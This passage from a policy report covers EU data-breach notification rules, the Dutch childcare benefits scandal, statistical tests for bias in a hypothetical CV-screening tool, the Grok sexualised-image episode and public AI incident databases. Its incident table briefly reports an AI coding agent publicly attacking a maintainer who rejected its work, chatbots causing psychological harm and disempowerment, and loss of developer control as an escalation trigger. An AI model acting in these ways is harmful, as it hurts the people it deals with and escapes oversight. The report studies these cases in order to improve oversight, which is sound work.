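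These duties fall on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data. A processor, which handles data on a controller's behalf, only has to inform the controller. Suppose the supplier of the CV tool acts as a processor for its forty customers, and a bug sends applicants' scores to the wrong recruiters. The supplier must tell all forty employers, and each employer then decides whether the risk to its own applicants is worth reporting, so the same bug could lead to anywhere from none to forty notifications.

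The 72 hours run from when the controller becomes aware of the breach. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, says in its *Guidelines 9/2022* (2023) that a controller is aware once it is reasonably certain that a security incident has compromised personal data. The controller may first investigate for a short time, and it can send details in stages. The notification describes what happened, roughly how many people it affects, the likely consequences and what the controller is doing about them.

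A controller doesn't have to work out whether it broke the law before reporting a breach. The AI Act's rights clause is so hard to apply because it does raise that question. An organisation with good security can still suffer a breach, so notifying the regulator doesn't amount to admitting a violation. A notification can lead to a fine, but German authorities may not use it to fine the company that sent it unless the company agrees.

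A data breach can be reportable because of the harm it might cause, even if no one has shown that harm occurred. The GDPR's preamble lists possible harms, including discrimination, identity theft, financial loss, damage to reputation and loss of control over one's own data. A controller is exempt from reporting only if a risk is unlikely, and the EDPB advises controllers to notify when in doubt. Failing to notify can lead to a fine of up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

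A controller does not have to tell the people affected if, for example, strong encryption makes the data useless to a thief. If contacting everyone individually would take disproportionate effort, it can make a public announcement instead. The authority may disagree with the controller's view of the risk and order it to tell people, but only if the authority knows about the breach.

### How to judge the risk

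According to the EDPB, the risk depends on the kind of breach, the sensitivity and amount of the data, how easily someone could identify the people affected, how badly the breach could hurt them and whether they are especially vulnerable. The number of people affected also matters, but a breach can be severe even if it affects only one person, so a rule like the Commission's large-scale test for AI incidents would not fit here.

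The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) worked through 18 cases in its *Guidelines 01/2021* (2021). In one, the organiser of a course in legal English accidentally sent the list of participants to 15 people who had taken an earlier course, instead of to a hotel. The list gave the names and email addresses of 15 participants and showed that two were lactose intolerant. The organiser noticed at once and asked the recipients to delete it. Although an intolerance is health data, which EU law protects more strictly, the EDPB saw no likely risk, so the organiser only had to record the mistake.

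In another case, a public employment office emailed jobseekers about training courses and accidentally attached a file with the names, addresses and social security numbers of more than 60,000 of them. The office asked recipients to delete the file but couldn't check whether they had, and the social security numbers could be used for identity theft. The Board rated the risk as high, so the office had to notify both the authority and the jobseekers.

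The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, turned this kind of judgement into arithmetic in its 2013 recommendations on the severity of data breaches. The EDPB points controllers to the method but doesn't require it. The formula is:

SE = DPC × EI + CB

DPC, the data processing context, runs from 1 for simple data such as contact details to 4 for sensitive data such as diagnoses, and the assessor can adjust it if the data reveal more or less than usual. EI, the ease of identification, runs from 0.25 to 1. CB, the circumstances of the breach, adds points for lost confidentiality, integrity or availability, and another 0.5 for malice. Severity (SE) is low below 2, medium from 2 to below 3, high from 3 to below 4, and very high from 4 up.

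In the hypothetical insurer's leak of 10,000 customers' data, for example, the health data score 4. If the AI assistant displayed names and dates of birth, identification scores 1. The loss of confidentiality adds 0.25 because the insurer can see from its logs which users saw the data. It would add 0.5 if the number of recipients were unknown. The severity is therefore 4 × 1 + 0.25 = 4.25, which is very high.

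| Version of the leak | DPC | EI | CB | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnoses with names and dates of birth | 4 | 1 | 0.25 | 4.25, very high |
| Sprained ankles with names and dates of birth | 2 | 1 | 0.25 | 2.25, medium |
| Diagnoses with only a customer number | 4 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.25, low |
| Diagnoses with names, which a thief posts online | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5, very high |

The calculation doesn't include the number of customers. The leak would still score 4.25 if it exposed only one person, although ENISA asks assessors to flag separately any breach that affects more than 100 people. This is almost the reverse of DORA's approach, which counts clients. Multiplying by EI makes sense because a diagnosis that nobody can connect to a person does little damage.

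The scores look more exact than they are. Two assessors could easily disagree about whether a sprained ankle should score 2 or 3, and the higher score would move the leak from medium to high. ENISA's levels also predate the GDPR and don't correspond to its thresholds.

The method can't score the CV tool's bias. CB covers data that someone saw, altered or lost access to, and has no entry for data that an authorised company used unfairly. An assessor could still multiply DPC by EI, but the result would measure only how sensitive the applicants' data were.

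### What authorities do with the notifications

DLA Piper counted an average of 443 notifications a day across Europe in the year to late January 2026, 22% more than the year before. That is more than 160,000 a year. Ireland's Data Protection Commission received 7,781 valid notifications in 2024, and about half concerned letters or emails that went to the wrong person.

For most breach notifications, an authority checks whether the controller judged the risk sensibly and dealt with the problem, and closes the file. A few lead to large investigations. In September 2018 Facebook notified the Irish authority that attackers had exploited a flaw in a feature that let users preview their own profiles. The breach affected about 29 million accounts worldwide, about three million of them in Europe. In December 2024 the authority fined the company, by then called Meta, €251 million. Of that, €11 million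 was for an incomplete notification and poor records of the breach, and €240 million was for designing the product without adequate data protection, a fault the authority might never have examined without the notification.

Authorities also look for patterns across notifications that a single company could not see in its own breach. The French authority, CNIL, received 5,629 notifications in 2024, and the number of breaches that affected more than a million people doubled in a year. When CNIL reviewed the large breaches, it repeatedly found that attackers had logged in with stolen passwords and that organisations hadn't noticed until the data were on sale. Many of the incidents also involved a subcontractor. In response, CNIL told organisations with very large databases to require a second proof of identity at login.

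### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

From about 2005 to 2019, the Dutch tax authority, which also pays childcare benefits, wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters and demanded money back, often tens of thousands of euros. A missing signature or a small unpaid contribution could cost a family a whole year's benefit. By 2025 nearly 70,000 parents had applied for redress, and the government had recognised more than 40,000 of them as victims.

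From 2013, the tax authority used a risk classification model that scored applications for the likelihood of errors or fraud to help choose which ones to check. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how officials reviewed the highest-scoring applications without learning why the model had picked them. For part of that period, one of the model's inputs was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The scandal also arose because officials interpreted the law as requiring full repayment after small errors, and for years the courts agreed with them.

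The tax authority also kept a blacklist, the Fraude Signalering Voorziening, of people it suspected of tax or benefits fraud. The list included about 270,000 people, some of them children. Someone on it could be refused a debt repayment plan, often without knowing the list existed.

No breach notification brought any of this to light. In 2014 the tax authority stopped the benefits of about 300 parents who used the same childminding agency in Eindhoven. A lawyer, Eva González Pérez, fought their cases, and in 2017 the National Ombudsman found that the tax authority had treated families unfairly. Journalists at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws and several members of parliament then pursued the story. The journalists exposed the blacklist in February 2020, and the tax authority switched it off. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

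The Dutch data protection authority imposed two fines. The first, of €2.75 million in December 2021, was for using nationality in unlawful and discriminatory ways. The tax authority had kept records of the second nationality of 1.4 million Dutch people long after it should have deleted them, and had used applicants' nationality in the risk model and to look for organised fraud.

The second fine, of €3.7 million in April 2022, concerned the blacklist. The tax authority had no legal basis or clearly defined purpose for the list, kept inaccurate information on it, and retained information for too long. The fine included €500,000 for weak security and €450,000 for involving the authority's own data protection officer too late. Neither fine was for failing to notify a breach.

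### Whether unlawful profiling could count as a breach

The Netherlands began requiring organisations to report data breaches in 2016, two years before the GDPR applied. The tax authority was using the risk model and the blacklist at the time, and both put people's rights at serious risk. If risk alone triggered the duty to report, the authority would have had to report them.

Arguably, it did have to. Article 5(1)(f) of the GDPR requires organisations to keep data secure, including against "unauthorised or unlawful processing". The EDPB says a breach can involve disclosure to the wrong people "or any other form of processing which violates the GDPR". Read broadly, that would cover a model that discriminates by nationality.

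The argument is weak because the Board's guidelines also describe a breach as a type of security incident, and Article 4(12) ends with a closed list of results: the data must be destroyed, lost, altered, disclosed or accessed. The officials who ran the risk model were entitled to open the files and left them intact. They used the files unlawfully, but nobody bypassed any safeguard.

The blacklist is slightly different because its security was poor. If an employee had looked up a neighbour without a work reason, that would have been unauthorised access and possibly a notifiable breach. But the notification would have covered only that lookup. The tax authority could have responded by tightening access, and 270,000 people would have stayed on the list.

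The GDPR's nearest equivalent to a report about harmful profiling is the consultation required by Article 36. An organisation that plans risky processing must first assess its impact, and must consult the data protection authority if the assessment shows a high risk that it can't reduce. This works only if the organisation assesses its plans honestly and admits when its safeguards fall short. The tax authority identified serious problems with the blacklist in an internal assessment about a year before the journalists did, but kept using the list.

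The words "breach of security" tie the duty to report to an event that staff can usually recognise. An IT department can usually tell that a file went to the wrong address or that someone copied a database, and when. Without those words, a rule requiring a report whenever processing puts rights at risk would again leave the organisation to decide within days whether its own profiling is lawful. A better substitute would be another fact that staff can recognise, such as the discovery that a fraud model uses nationality, or a finding by the organisation's own data protection officer that a system is unlawful.

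### The proposal to notify only high-risk breaches

EU legislators, by contrast, may narrow the existing duty. On 19 November 2025, the European Commission presented two measures to simplify digital rules (Hitchcock, 2026, *EU Digital Omnibus Package*). One led to the postponement of the AI Act's duties. The other would amend the GDPR and other laws.

Under the proposed Article 33, a controller would notify the authority only if a breach was likely to cause a high risk, and would have 96 hours to do so instead of 72. The threshold for telling the authority would be the same as for telling the people affected. The EDPB would write a common form and a list of circumstances that make a high risk likely. According to the European Parliament's summary of the proposal, *Simplification of the digital legislative framework*, the Commission expects the whole package, including the breach notification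 changes, to save at least €5 billion by 2029.

The supporters include the authorities that would receive fewer reports. *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*, a set of slides on the negotiations, notes that the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor backed both the higher threshold and the longer deadline in a joint opinion of February 2026, although they opposed other parts of the proposal. Their support deserves weight because they know how many of the notifications their staff read are uninformative.

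EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups, objects that authorities would learn of far fewer breaches, and learn of them later, which would weaken their oversight. It accepts that a common form could make reports more consistent, but it thinks the authorities, not the Commission, should have the last word on what counts as a high risk.

Member states' governments accepted the higher threshold but went back and forth on the deadline. The Council of the EU (2026), where they negotiate, drafted a compromise that restored the 72 hours. It also gave the EDPB responsibility for the lists of high-risk and other circumstances and stated that controllers would still have to record every breach. *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (Council of the EU, 2026), a presidency note of June 2026, explains that the 72 hours were kept because authorities should hear about breaches quickly if only grave ones remain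 notifiable. But the note returned to 96 hours because several governments wanted more simplification. Denmark, for example, had complained in comments to the Council that little simplification was left in the package.

The presidency's original reasoning was better, because if a higher threshold removes minor cases, a longer deadline delays only the serious ones. A controller that needs more time can already send its notification in stages. The note also records that many governments were unhappy that the Commission had published no impact assessment, so there is no official estimate of how many fewer notifications authorities would receive.

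The Council of the EU settled its negotiating position on 21 October 2026, as its *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced. The position keeps the 96-hour deadline but changes which breaches controllers must notify, according to Diario Sabemos' *Bruselas quiere simplificar el RGPD* (2026). The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) adds that controllers would report through national portals instead of the single EU portal the Commission wanted.

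The European Parliament is further behind. Its members saw a first draft report on 13 July and are due to negotiate amendments after the summer (Tar, 2026, *EU lawmakers' first draft sets stage for changes to Digital Omnibus package*). MLex's *Stronger privacy safeguards proposed for EU Digital Omnibus* describes a draft that would strengthen privacy protections and undo some of the relief for companies. Parliament had no position when the Council agreed its own, and the two can't start negotiating until Parliament has one (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*). For now, the 72 hours and the lower threshold still apply.

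### What authorities would stop seeing

The change would end the duty to notify the authority of breaches that carry some risk but not a high one. In a typical EDPB case from 2021, ransomware locked an agricultural company's files on a few dozen employees and customers. The company had no electronic backup, but the attacker apparently hadn't copied the files. Staff rebuilt the data from paper in five working days, and some deliveries were late. The company must notify the authority under the present rules, though not the people affected. Under the proposal it would only have to note the breach in its own records.

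Losing that one report would do little harm. Many of the misdirected-letter reports that make up half of Ireland's notifications would also disappear, probably without much loss. The loss is greater when small breaches share a cause. If the CV tool's bug sent one applicant's scores to the wrong recruiter at each of forty employers, ENISA's formula might give each case 2 × 1 + 0.25 = 2.25, or medium. Each employer could reasonably conclude that the risk wasn't high, and no authority would learn that the same software had failed forty times.

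The proposal would also remove a check on controllers' judgement. At present, a controller that underestimates a high risk will often still notify the authority, which can correct the assessment and order the controller to tell the people affected. Under the proposal, a controller that made the same mistake would tell nobody. People won't complain about a breach they haven't heard of, so the authority would be unlikely to find out unless the data turned up somewhere. Controllers that fear bad publicity would also have a reason to rate a high risk as medium.

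The EDPB's lists would limit this by taking some of the judgement away from controllers. Digital Watch's *EDPB adopts common data breach notification template for GDPR compliance* reports that the EDPB has already adopted a common notification form, which should make the remaining reports easier to compare between countries. Records of smaller breaches would still exist, and an authority could ask to see them. But it would need a reason to ask a particular company, and until now a notification has often been that reason.

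Legislators could keep most of the savings and still let authorities see patterns in minor breaches. Controllers already have to record every breach, so they could send the authority a yearly count of the minor ones, with the causes and the software involved, much as drug companies do in periodic safety reports. Processors could do the same for faults that affected several customers. The supplier of the CV tool, for example, would know about all forty misdirected scores, while each employer would know about only one.

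## Harms that show only in rates

The supplier is also the only company that could measure the CV tool's bias reliably. Each employer can compare the pass rates of its own male and female applicants, but a gap among 500 people could easily be due to chance. Nothing happens at any one employer that anyone would recognise as an incident, so a duty to report incidents never applies.

### One employer's figures and forty employers' figures

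To judge whether a gap could be due to chance, a statistician divides it by its standard error, the typical size of the gaps that chance alone would produce:

z = (m − w) / √[p(1 − p)(1/M + 1/W)]

Here m and w are the pass rates of men and women, p is the overall pass rate, and M and W are the numbers of men and women who applied. By convention, a z above 1.96 counts as statistically significant, because chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 5% of the time.

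| | Men who passed | Women who passed | Standard error | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One employer | 75 of 250 (30%) | 60 of 250 (24%) | 4.0 points | 1.5 |
| Forty employers | 3,000 of 10,000 (30%) | 2,400 of 10,000 (24%) | 0.6 points | 9.6 |

If the tool were fair, about 13% of employers would see a gap of six points or more in either direction, so a single employer could reasonably attribute its gap to chance. Chance is not a plausible explanation for the gap across all forty employers. Combining the figures of just two employers would give a z-score of 2.1, but companies that compete for staff seldom share data on whom they reject.

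Real figures would also vary between employers. If they varied by chance around these rates, about a third of the employers would find a significant gap. Those employers couldn't tell whether the cause was the tool, their own job advert or bad luck.

American regulators have a simpler test, the four-fifths rule, which federal agencies adopted in 1978 as a rule of thumb. A group's pass rate suggests discrimination if it is less than 80% of the highest group's rate. The CV tool's ratio is 24/30, or exactly 0.80, so it passes. Pooling the forty employers' results doesn't change the ratio. If one more woman had failed at any employer, the ratio there would have been 0.79, below the threshold. The agencies' guidelines also count smaller differences if they are statistically significant and matter in practice, but 500 applicants at one employer are too few to show that this difference is statistically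 significant.

Someone has to combine the figures deliberately to find harms that show only in rates. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* observes that many reporting systems handle complaints one by one and never deliberately aggregate them, and that these systems seem to have achieved little beyond the individual reports.

### Harms with no start date

Gomez and colleagues use the term "standing conditions" for continuing, low-severity harms that affect a large population and have no distinct start, no end and no single incident to isolate. Their examples are psychological harm from chatbots, gradual manipulation and the slow erosion of reliable information. A standing condition differs from a hazard because the harm is already happening.

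AI companies have published some of the evidence themselves. Gomez and colleagues cite OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users showed signs of a mental health crisis, and Anthropic's analysis of 1.5 million conversations with its model Claude. Fewer than one in 1,000 of those conversations had a severe potential to disempower the user, but the share grew between late 2024 and late 2025.

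An ordinary reporting rule doesn't work for such figures. If the rule requires a report whenever harm has occurred in several countries, the company meets that condition every day. It would either have to report permanently, which would give a regulator no information, or never report.

### A stress test of reporting criteria

Gomez and colleagues tested how well reporting criteria cope with real cases. They built a framework for deciding which AI incidents need an international response, and chose its eight criteria from 27 candidates that they found in AI laws, incident databases and the rules of other fields:

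1. **Causation:** whether AI was a causal factor, and how confident the assessor is.
2. **Scope:** whether an existing exclusion applies, such as one for military systems.
3. **Immediate escalation:** whether a model helped with weapons of mass destruction, someone stole a model's weights or the developer lost control, regardless of harm.
4. **Pattern:** whether the incident shares a root cause with others in a set period, in which case the assessor treats them as one.
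5. **Harm:** whether the harm fits a recognised category and reaches level 4 or 5 of five.
6. **Cross-border spread:** whether containing the incident takes international coordination.
7. **Irreversibility:** whether permanent damage in one country affects others.
8. **Near miss:** whether a narrowly averted incident exposed a weakness that other systems or countries share.

An assessor goes through the criteria in order and decides whether to escalate the incident, issue an alert so that countries can share information or offer help, or discard it. For each of ten incidents, the assessors asked which step of the framework would have triggered a response and what evidence was available at the time. They then varied details such as the number of countries or access to the developer's data to see when the answer changed.

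| Incident | Result |
|---|---|
| State-backed hackers used Claude Code for espionage | Escalate |
| Grok users made sexualised images of real people | Escalate |
| A platform for AI agents exposed email addresses and 1.5 million access tokens | Alert |
| Chatbot users suffered psychological harm | Escalate |
| An AI coding agent publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its work | Alert |
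| Indian authorities stopped an alleged ricin plot, with AI's role unconfirmed | Discard |
| The Israeli military reportedly used AI to identify targets | Discard |
| OpenAI allegedly didn't warn authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting | Discard |
| Russian military intelligence funded influence campaigns that used AI-generated news | Escalate |
| A pro-Kremlin network planted disinformation in AI training data | Escalate |

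The framework worked well for sudden, severe events with a clear cause, such as the hacking. It had trouble with the Grok images and the chatbot users, because nobody could say, for any single conversation, whether the harm would have happened without the AI. Both cases escalated only after the assessors grouped many small events under criterion 4, even though neither had reached level 4 in any one category.

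They trace the difficulties to four design faults in current rules. Some triggers require confirmed harm even when the danger is obvious earlier, as when someone steals a model's weights and the developer can't see what happens next. Most rules assess incidents one at a time, so harms that accumulate across incidents never reach the threshold. Some rules, like the AI Act's rights clause, use legal concepts that a developer can't measure in its own data. All of them assume a distinct event, so they exclude ongoing conditions.

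Better triggers alone wouldn't fix this, because a trigger depends on agreed definitions of harm and on someone having the data to apply them. For most types of incident, developers hold the early data, and they have the least incentive to report. Gomez and colleagues treat this as an argument for compulsory reporting.

None of the ten incidents was a case of discrimination, and the authors acknowledge that other assessors might have judged some of them differently. If someone had already pooled the figures, the CV tool would probably lead to an alert. It affects four countries, but its harm is level 2 or 3 on the MIT scale that the framework uses for harm categories. Without pooled figures, the case would never reach an assessor.

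### Grok's images

The Grok case shows how quickly a rate can change, and that measuring it depends on who can see the outputs. Grok's image feature went live on X, Elon Musk's social network, on 29 December 2025, and users began asking the chatbot to undress people in photographs. Grok posted the results publicly, so outsiders could sample them.

Deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh analysed a day's posts and found about 6,700 images an hour that were sexually suggestive or undressed someone, according to Bloomberg's *Musk's Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026). Gomez and colleagues call this the peak, but later estimates imply higher hourly averages. The New York Times (2026) estimated that Grok posted at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women, or at least 41% of its image posts. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, also counted images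 of men and children and estimated three million, or 65%, over 11 days, which is more than 11,000 an hour.

The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* explains the higher figure. The group used AI to help classify 20,000 of about 4.6 million images, found 12,995 sexualised ones and scaled up. Its estimate of about 23,000 sexualised images of children rests on 101 images in the sample, so sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (AI Forensics, 2026) used a different definition and found people in minimal clothing in 53% of more than 20,000 images. A legal limit on such a rate would need a single definition that applies to everyone.

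X restricted image generation to paying users on 9 January and announced on 14 January that Grok would stop editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothes. Holyrood's *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month* reports that 29 of the 101 images of children were still online a day later.

Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States had opened investigations by then. The European Commission is investigating under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. This duty suits continuing harms better than incident reporting does, because it doesn't depend on a specific event. In November 2026 the Commission used the act against another continuing harm, in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*, which concerns the "rabbit hole effect" of TikTok's recommendations.

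A company can leave a risk out of its own assessment. X never mentioned Grok in its three annual risk reports, as Vergnolle (2026) notes in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, and in one of them it rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". The Commission's investigation still had no outcome in early December.

The EU's ban on AI systems that make such images has applied since 2 December 2026. National authorities and the AI Office enforce it, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. The European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply* says the Commission has also asked Apple, Google and Meta how they keep the apps off their services, and is consulting on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027. Enforcement has started unevenly. The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect*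 (2026) reports that 81 members of the European Parliament warned that Belgium, Austria and Croatia lack a proper framework to enforce the ban. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) found that nine of the ten most popular sites were still accessible.

Because the ban adds no reporting duty, authorities will depend on complaints and on outsiders who count the images. A woman who finds an altered photograph of herself can complain, unlike a woman whom the CV tool rejected. But only the company can count images that an app delivers privately. A reporting duty tied to the rate of altered images would probably have applied to Grok within a day or two of the launch.

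### Reporting an abnormal rate

Medical device manufacturers already have a duty of this kind. Article 88 of *Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017) requires them to report any statistically significant increase in the frequency or severity of incidents that aren't individually serious, if the increase could significantly affect a device's balance of benefits and risks. The manufacturer has to state in advance how many incidents it expects, over what period, and how it will test for an increase. Authorities can make their own assessment and order the manufacturer to act.

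Suppose the maker of a warming blanket expects 20 minor burns a quarter and learns of 35. No single burn would be reportable, but chance alone would produce 35 or more less than once in 500 quarters, so the maker should report the trend.

The AI Act has no equivalent of the trend report in Article 88 of the Medical Device Regulation. Copying that article word for word would help with a sudden change like Grok's but not with the CV tool, which has passed 24% of women since it went on sale. A rule for discrimination would have to compare women's results with men's instead of comparing rates over time.

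For harms that always occur at some rate, Gomez and colleagues propose tolerance limits like those banks use for fraud. A bank expects some fraud every day and raises an alarm only when losses exceed a set level. The Bank of England similarly requires firms to decide in advance how much disruption to an important service would be intolerable. An AI company would report when the rate of a harm spiked above normal, rose for a sustained period or crossed a fixed limit. For example, if the share of OpenAI's users showing signs of crisis each week rose from 0.07% to 0.10%, more than 200,000 additional people a week would be affected.

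Tolerance limits would require companies to agree on categories of harm and then measure them continuously. OpenAI's "risk factors" and Anthropic's "disempowerment potential" overlap but differ, so nobody can compare them, and both companies have published only occasional measurements.

Regulators could also pool incidents that share a root cause, as DORA requires of financial firms. Gomez and colleagues distinguish technical causes, such as a common bug, from shared capabilities and shared circumstances, and would set a separate time window for each. Pooling would reveal the forty scores misdirected by the CV tool's bug. No employer has an incident to contribute that shows the tool's bias, so the supplier would have to pool ordinary results as well to reveal it.

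Adding up results across employers can mislead, though. Suppose one employer has 400 male and 100 female applicants and passes 40% of each group, while another has 100 male and 400 female applicants and passes 10% of each group. Together they pass 34% of men and 16% of women, because most of the women applied to the stricter employer. The supplier should therefore measure the gap within each employer and then combine the gaps. In the CV example the two methods agree, since every employer has equal numbers of men and women.

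### Testing complaints as they arrive

A regulator without access to company data could still look for patterns in complaints. In *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025) propose a test for groups that a system harms unusually often. The test requires complaints about the system and each group's share of its users and the people subject to it. A group that makes up 10% of loan applicants but 20% of complainants is overrepresented by a factor of 2. Disproportionality analysis, by contrast, compares complaints about one product with complaints about others.

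Some groups complain more readily than others, so overrepresentation doesn't prove greater harm. Dai and colleagues allow for this with a simple bound:

relative risk ≥ β / b

Here β is the minimum factor by which the group is overrepresented among complaints, and b is the maximum factor by which its ratio of complaints to actual harms could exceed the average. If β is 1.75 and b is 1.25, the group suffers the harm at least 1.4 times as often as the average person. The administrator has to assume a value for b, because it can't be calculated from complaints alone.

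The test runs again after every complaint. Repeating an ordinary significance test this way would eventually produce a false alarm, because each repeat adds another chance of one. One version of the test avoids this by simulating a gambler who starts with one euro and bets that the next complaint will come from a particular group. The odds are set so that the gambler can expect to make money only if the group is overrepresented by more than β. If it isn't, the chance of ever turning one euro into ten is at most one in ten, however long the betting continues, so large winnings are evidence of overrepresentation. The amount required rises in proportion to the number of groups tested. With 29 groups and a 10% limit on the chance of any false alarm, the one euro must grow to €290.

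Dai and colleagues replayed American reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination in 2021. Every version of the test flagged men aged 18 to 29 first among 29 groups by age and sex, and these men do face a higher risk. The versions needed between 34 and 111 reports to do so, depending also on β. The betting version with a β of 2 needed 61 and would have raised the alarm on 23 March. The example favours the test because the researchers knew in advance to look for myocarditis.

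In their second, harder example, they simulated complaints from 2019 data on mortgage applications to three large American lenders, in which reporters had already found racial disparities. They searched 115 groups, defined by race, sex and age, for those whose financially healthy applicants were refused unusually often. The table gives the average number of complaints before the betting version raised its first alarm, with the true relative risk of the group it found in brackets.

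| β | Healthiest applicants complain most | Everyone refused complains | Weakest applicants complain most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 638 (1.70) | 519 (1.65) | 403 (1.65) |
| 1.4 | 1,542 (1.77) | 1,073 (1.72) | 718 (1.68) |
| 1.6 | 4,157 (1.82) | 2,714 (1.75) | 1,688 (1.71) |
| 1.8 | 16,425 (1.98) | 9,977 (1.89) | 4,629 (1.76) |

The groups the test flagged were worse off, even when the wrong people complained. But a small increase in β multiplied the number of complaints needed, so Dai and colleagues advise starting with a low β and raising it, which their method permits. A faster version of the test was less reliable. With a β of 1.6 and complaints mainly from the weakest applicants, it needed only 271 complaints, but the groups it flagged had an average relative risk of 1.05, barely above normal.

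The method would do little for the women the CV tool rejected. Even if every rejected applicant complained, women would be overrepresented by a factor of only 1.04. Lowering β to 1 wouldn't help, because a fair tool would produce the same factor if rejected women complained about 9% more readily than rejected men. The test is better suited to harms that people notice and that fall heavily on one group, such as false face matches.

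### False alarms, sensitive data and baselines

Companies could object that constant testing would overwhelm regulators with false alarms. If forty employers each ran a conventional test at the 5% significance level every month, a perfectly fair tool would set off about 24 false alarms a year. Sequential tests like the one from Dai and colleagues largely solve this problem. In their vaccine data, correcting for testing many groups delayed the alarm only slightly.

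In very large samples, almost any gap is statistically significant. A gap of 1.3 percentage points would be significant with 20,000 applicants, and a gap of less than 0.2 points would be significant with two million. A reporting rule should therefore set a minimum gap as well as a statistical test, as the criteria for drug safety signals do by combining a minimum ratio with a chi-squared value.

Measuring a gap also requires knowing who belongs to which group. EU data protection law gives special protection to data on ethnicity, though not on sex, and many companies have avoided collecting ethnicity data. This is less of an obstacle now that the AI Act permits processing such data to check for bias. AKOS, the Slovenian regulator, explains in *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* that the permission applies only if anonymised or artificial data wouldn't do. The worry behind the restrictions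 is still reasonable, given what the Dutch tax authority did with records of nationality. A supplier could reduce the danger by keeping the data away from the people and software that make the decisions, and by sending the regulator only totals.

The choice of baseline is the hardest of these problems because it can decide the result. If recruiters used to pass 30% of men and 20% of women, the supplier could present the CV tool's 24% pass rate for women as an improvement. A comparison with the tool's first month would show no change. Only a comparison with equally qualified men would reveal the gap, and someone has to decide what "equally qualified" means. Under Article 88, the manufacturer sets the expected rate, and Gomez and colleagues warn that AI developers will set their own baselines if nobody else does. A regulator could at least require the supplier to choose a baseline before seeing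 the results, and to publish it.

### Colorado's abandoned duty

Colorado came close to requiring such reports. Its 2024 AI Act covered systems that help make important decisions about people, such as whom to hire. According to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*, developers would have had to disclose known risks of discrimination to the state's attorney general and to their customers within 90 days of discovering them. The law also required annual impact assessments, so companies couldn't have avoided reporting discrimination by never checking for it. The CV tool's supplier would have had 90 days to report the pooled gap, which is far more realistic than the two days the EU AI Act allows for a widespread infringement.

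The duty never took effect. In April 2026 Musk's company xAI challenged the law in federal court, mainly on free speech grounds, and the US Justice Department moved to join the case. Alston & Bird reports that Colorado's attorney general agreed to delay enforcement. In May, weeks before the law was due to apply, the legislature replaced it. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) attributes the change to growing concern about overregulation, including the Trump administration's efforts to override state AI laws.

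Colorado's replacement AI law applies from 1 January 2027. It drops the duty to report algorithmic discrimination, the duty to avoid it, and the annual assessments. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* lists what is left, mainly transparency, disclosure and record-keeping, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* explains that people will still receive information about important decisions that software helped to make about them. A rejected applicant may learn that a tool scored her, but the supplier won't have to tell the attorney general that the tool passes fewer women than men.

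## What public AI incident databases record and miss

Where no law makes a company report discrimination, the public usually hears about it from journalists, campaigners or people who sue. Three public databases collect such accounts: the AI Incident Database (AIID), the AIAAIC Repository, and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM). Entries in all three start with an allegation or a news story, and nobody is required to supply either.

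### How an event becomes an entry

The AI Incident Database (AIID) opened to the public in November 2020 and relies on contributors, most of whom send in news articles they happen to read. By mid-2026 it had received 5,866 submissions, 84% of them from 123 named people, according to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring*. Editors had turned the submissions into 1,460 incident records.

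*Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) tells the database's editors to look for a specific event, an identifiable AI system that helped to cause it, harm or credible near harm, and adequate evidence. Editors judge causation with a but-for test, as the Commission's draft guidance does. They record allegations without ruling on whether they are true.

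A harm doesn't have to be grave to qualify for the AIID. An unjustified account suspension can qualify, and so can interference with someone's civil liberties. The man whom police detained for two days after a false face match could therefore have his own AIID entry, although his case would not be reportable under the AI Act because it would fail the Commission's large-scale test.

AIAAIC began in June 2019 as a private project on the reputational risks of AI, according to OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, and it covers controversies as well as incidents. Sidhu and colleagues quote its definition of an incident, which requires a "sudden" event that "becomes public" and causes or potentially causes harm. A tool that has been biased since its first day doesn't easily meet the "sudden" requirement. But AIAAIC also invites cases in which secrecy about a system contributed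 to a controversy, through its public submission form, *Report an AI, algorithmic or automation incident or controversy*. People who suspect bias but can't inspect the system therefore have a better chance of getting their case recorded.

The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* (AIM) is largely automated. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a commercial news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then sort the AI-related events, about 1,000 a day, into incidents, hazards and unrelated news, and between 10 and 30 a day become entries. AIM uses the OECD's broad definition of an incident, which includes human rights violations. By mid-November 2026, it listed about 18,935 incidents and hazards.

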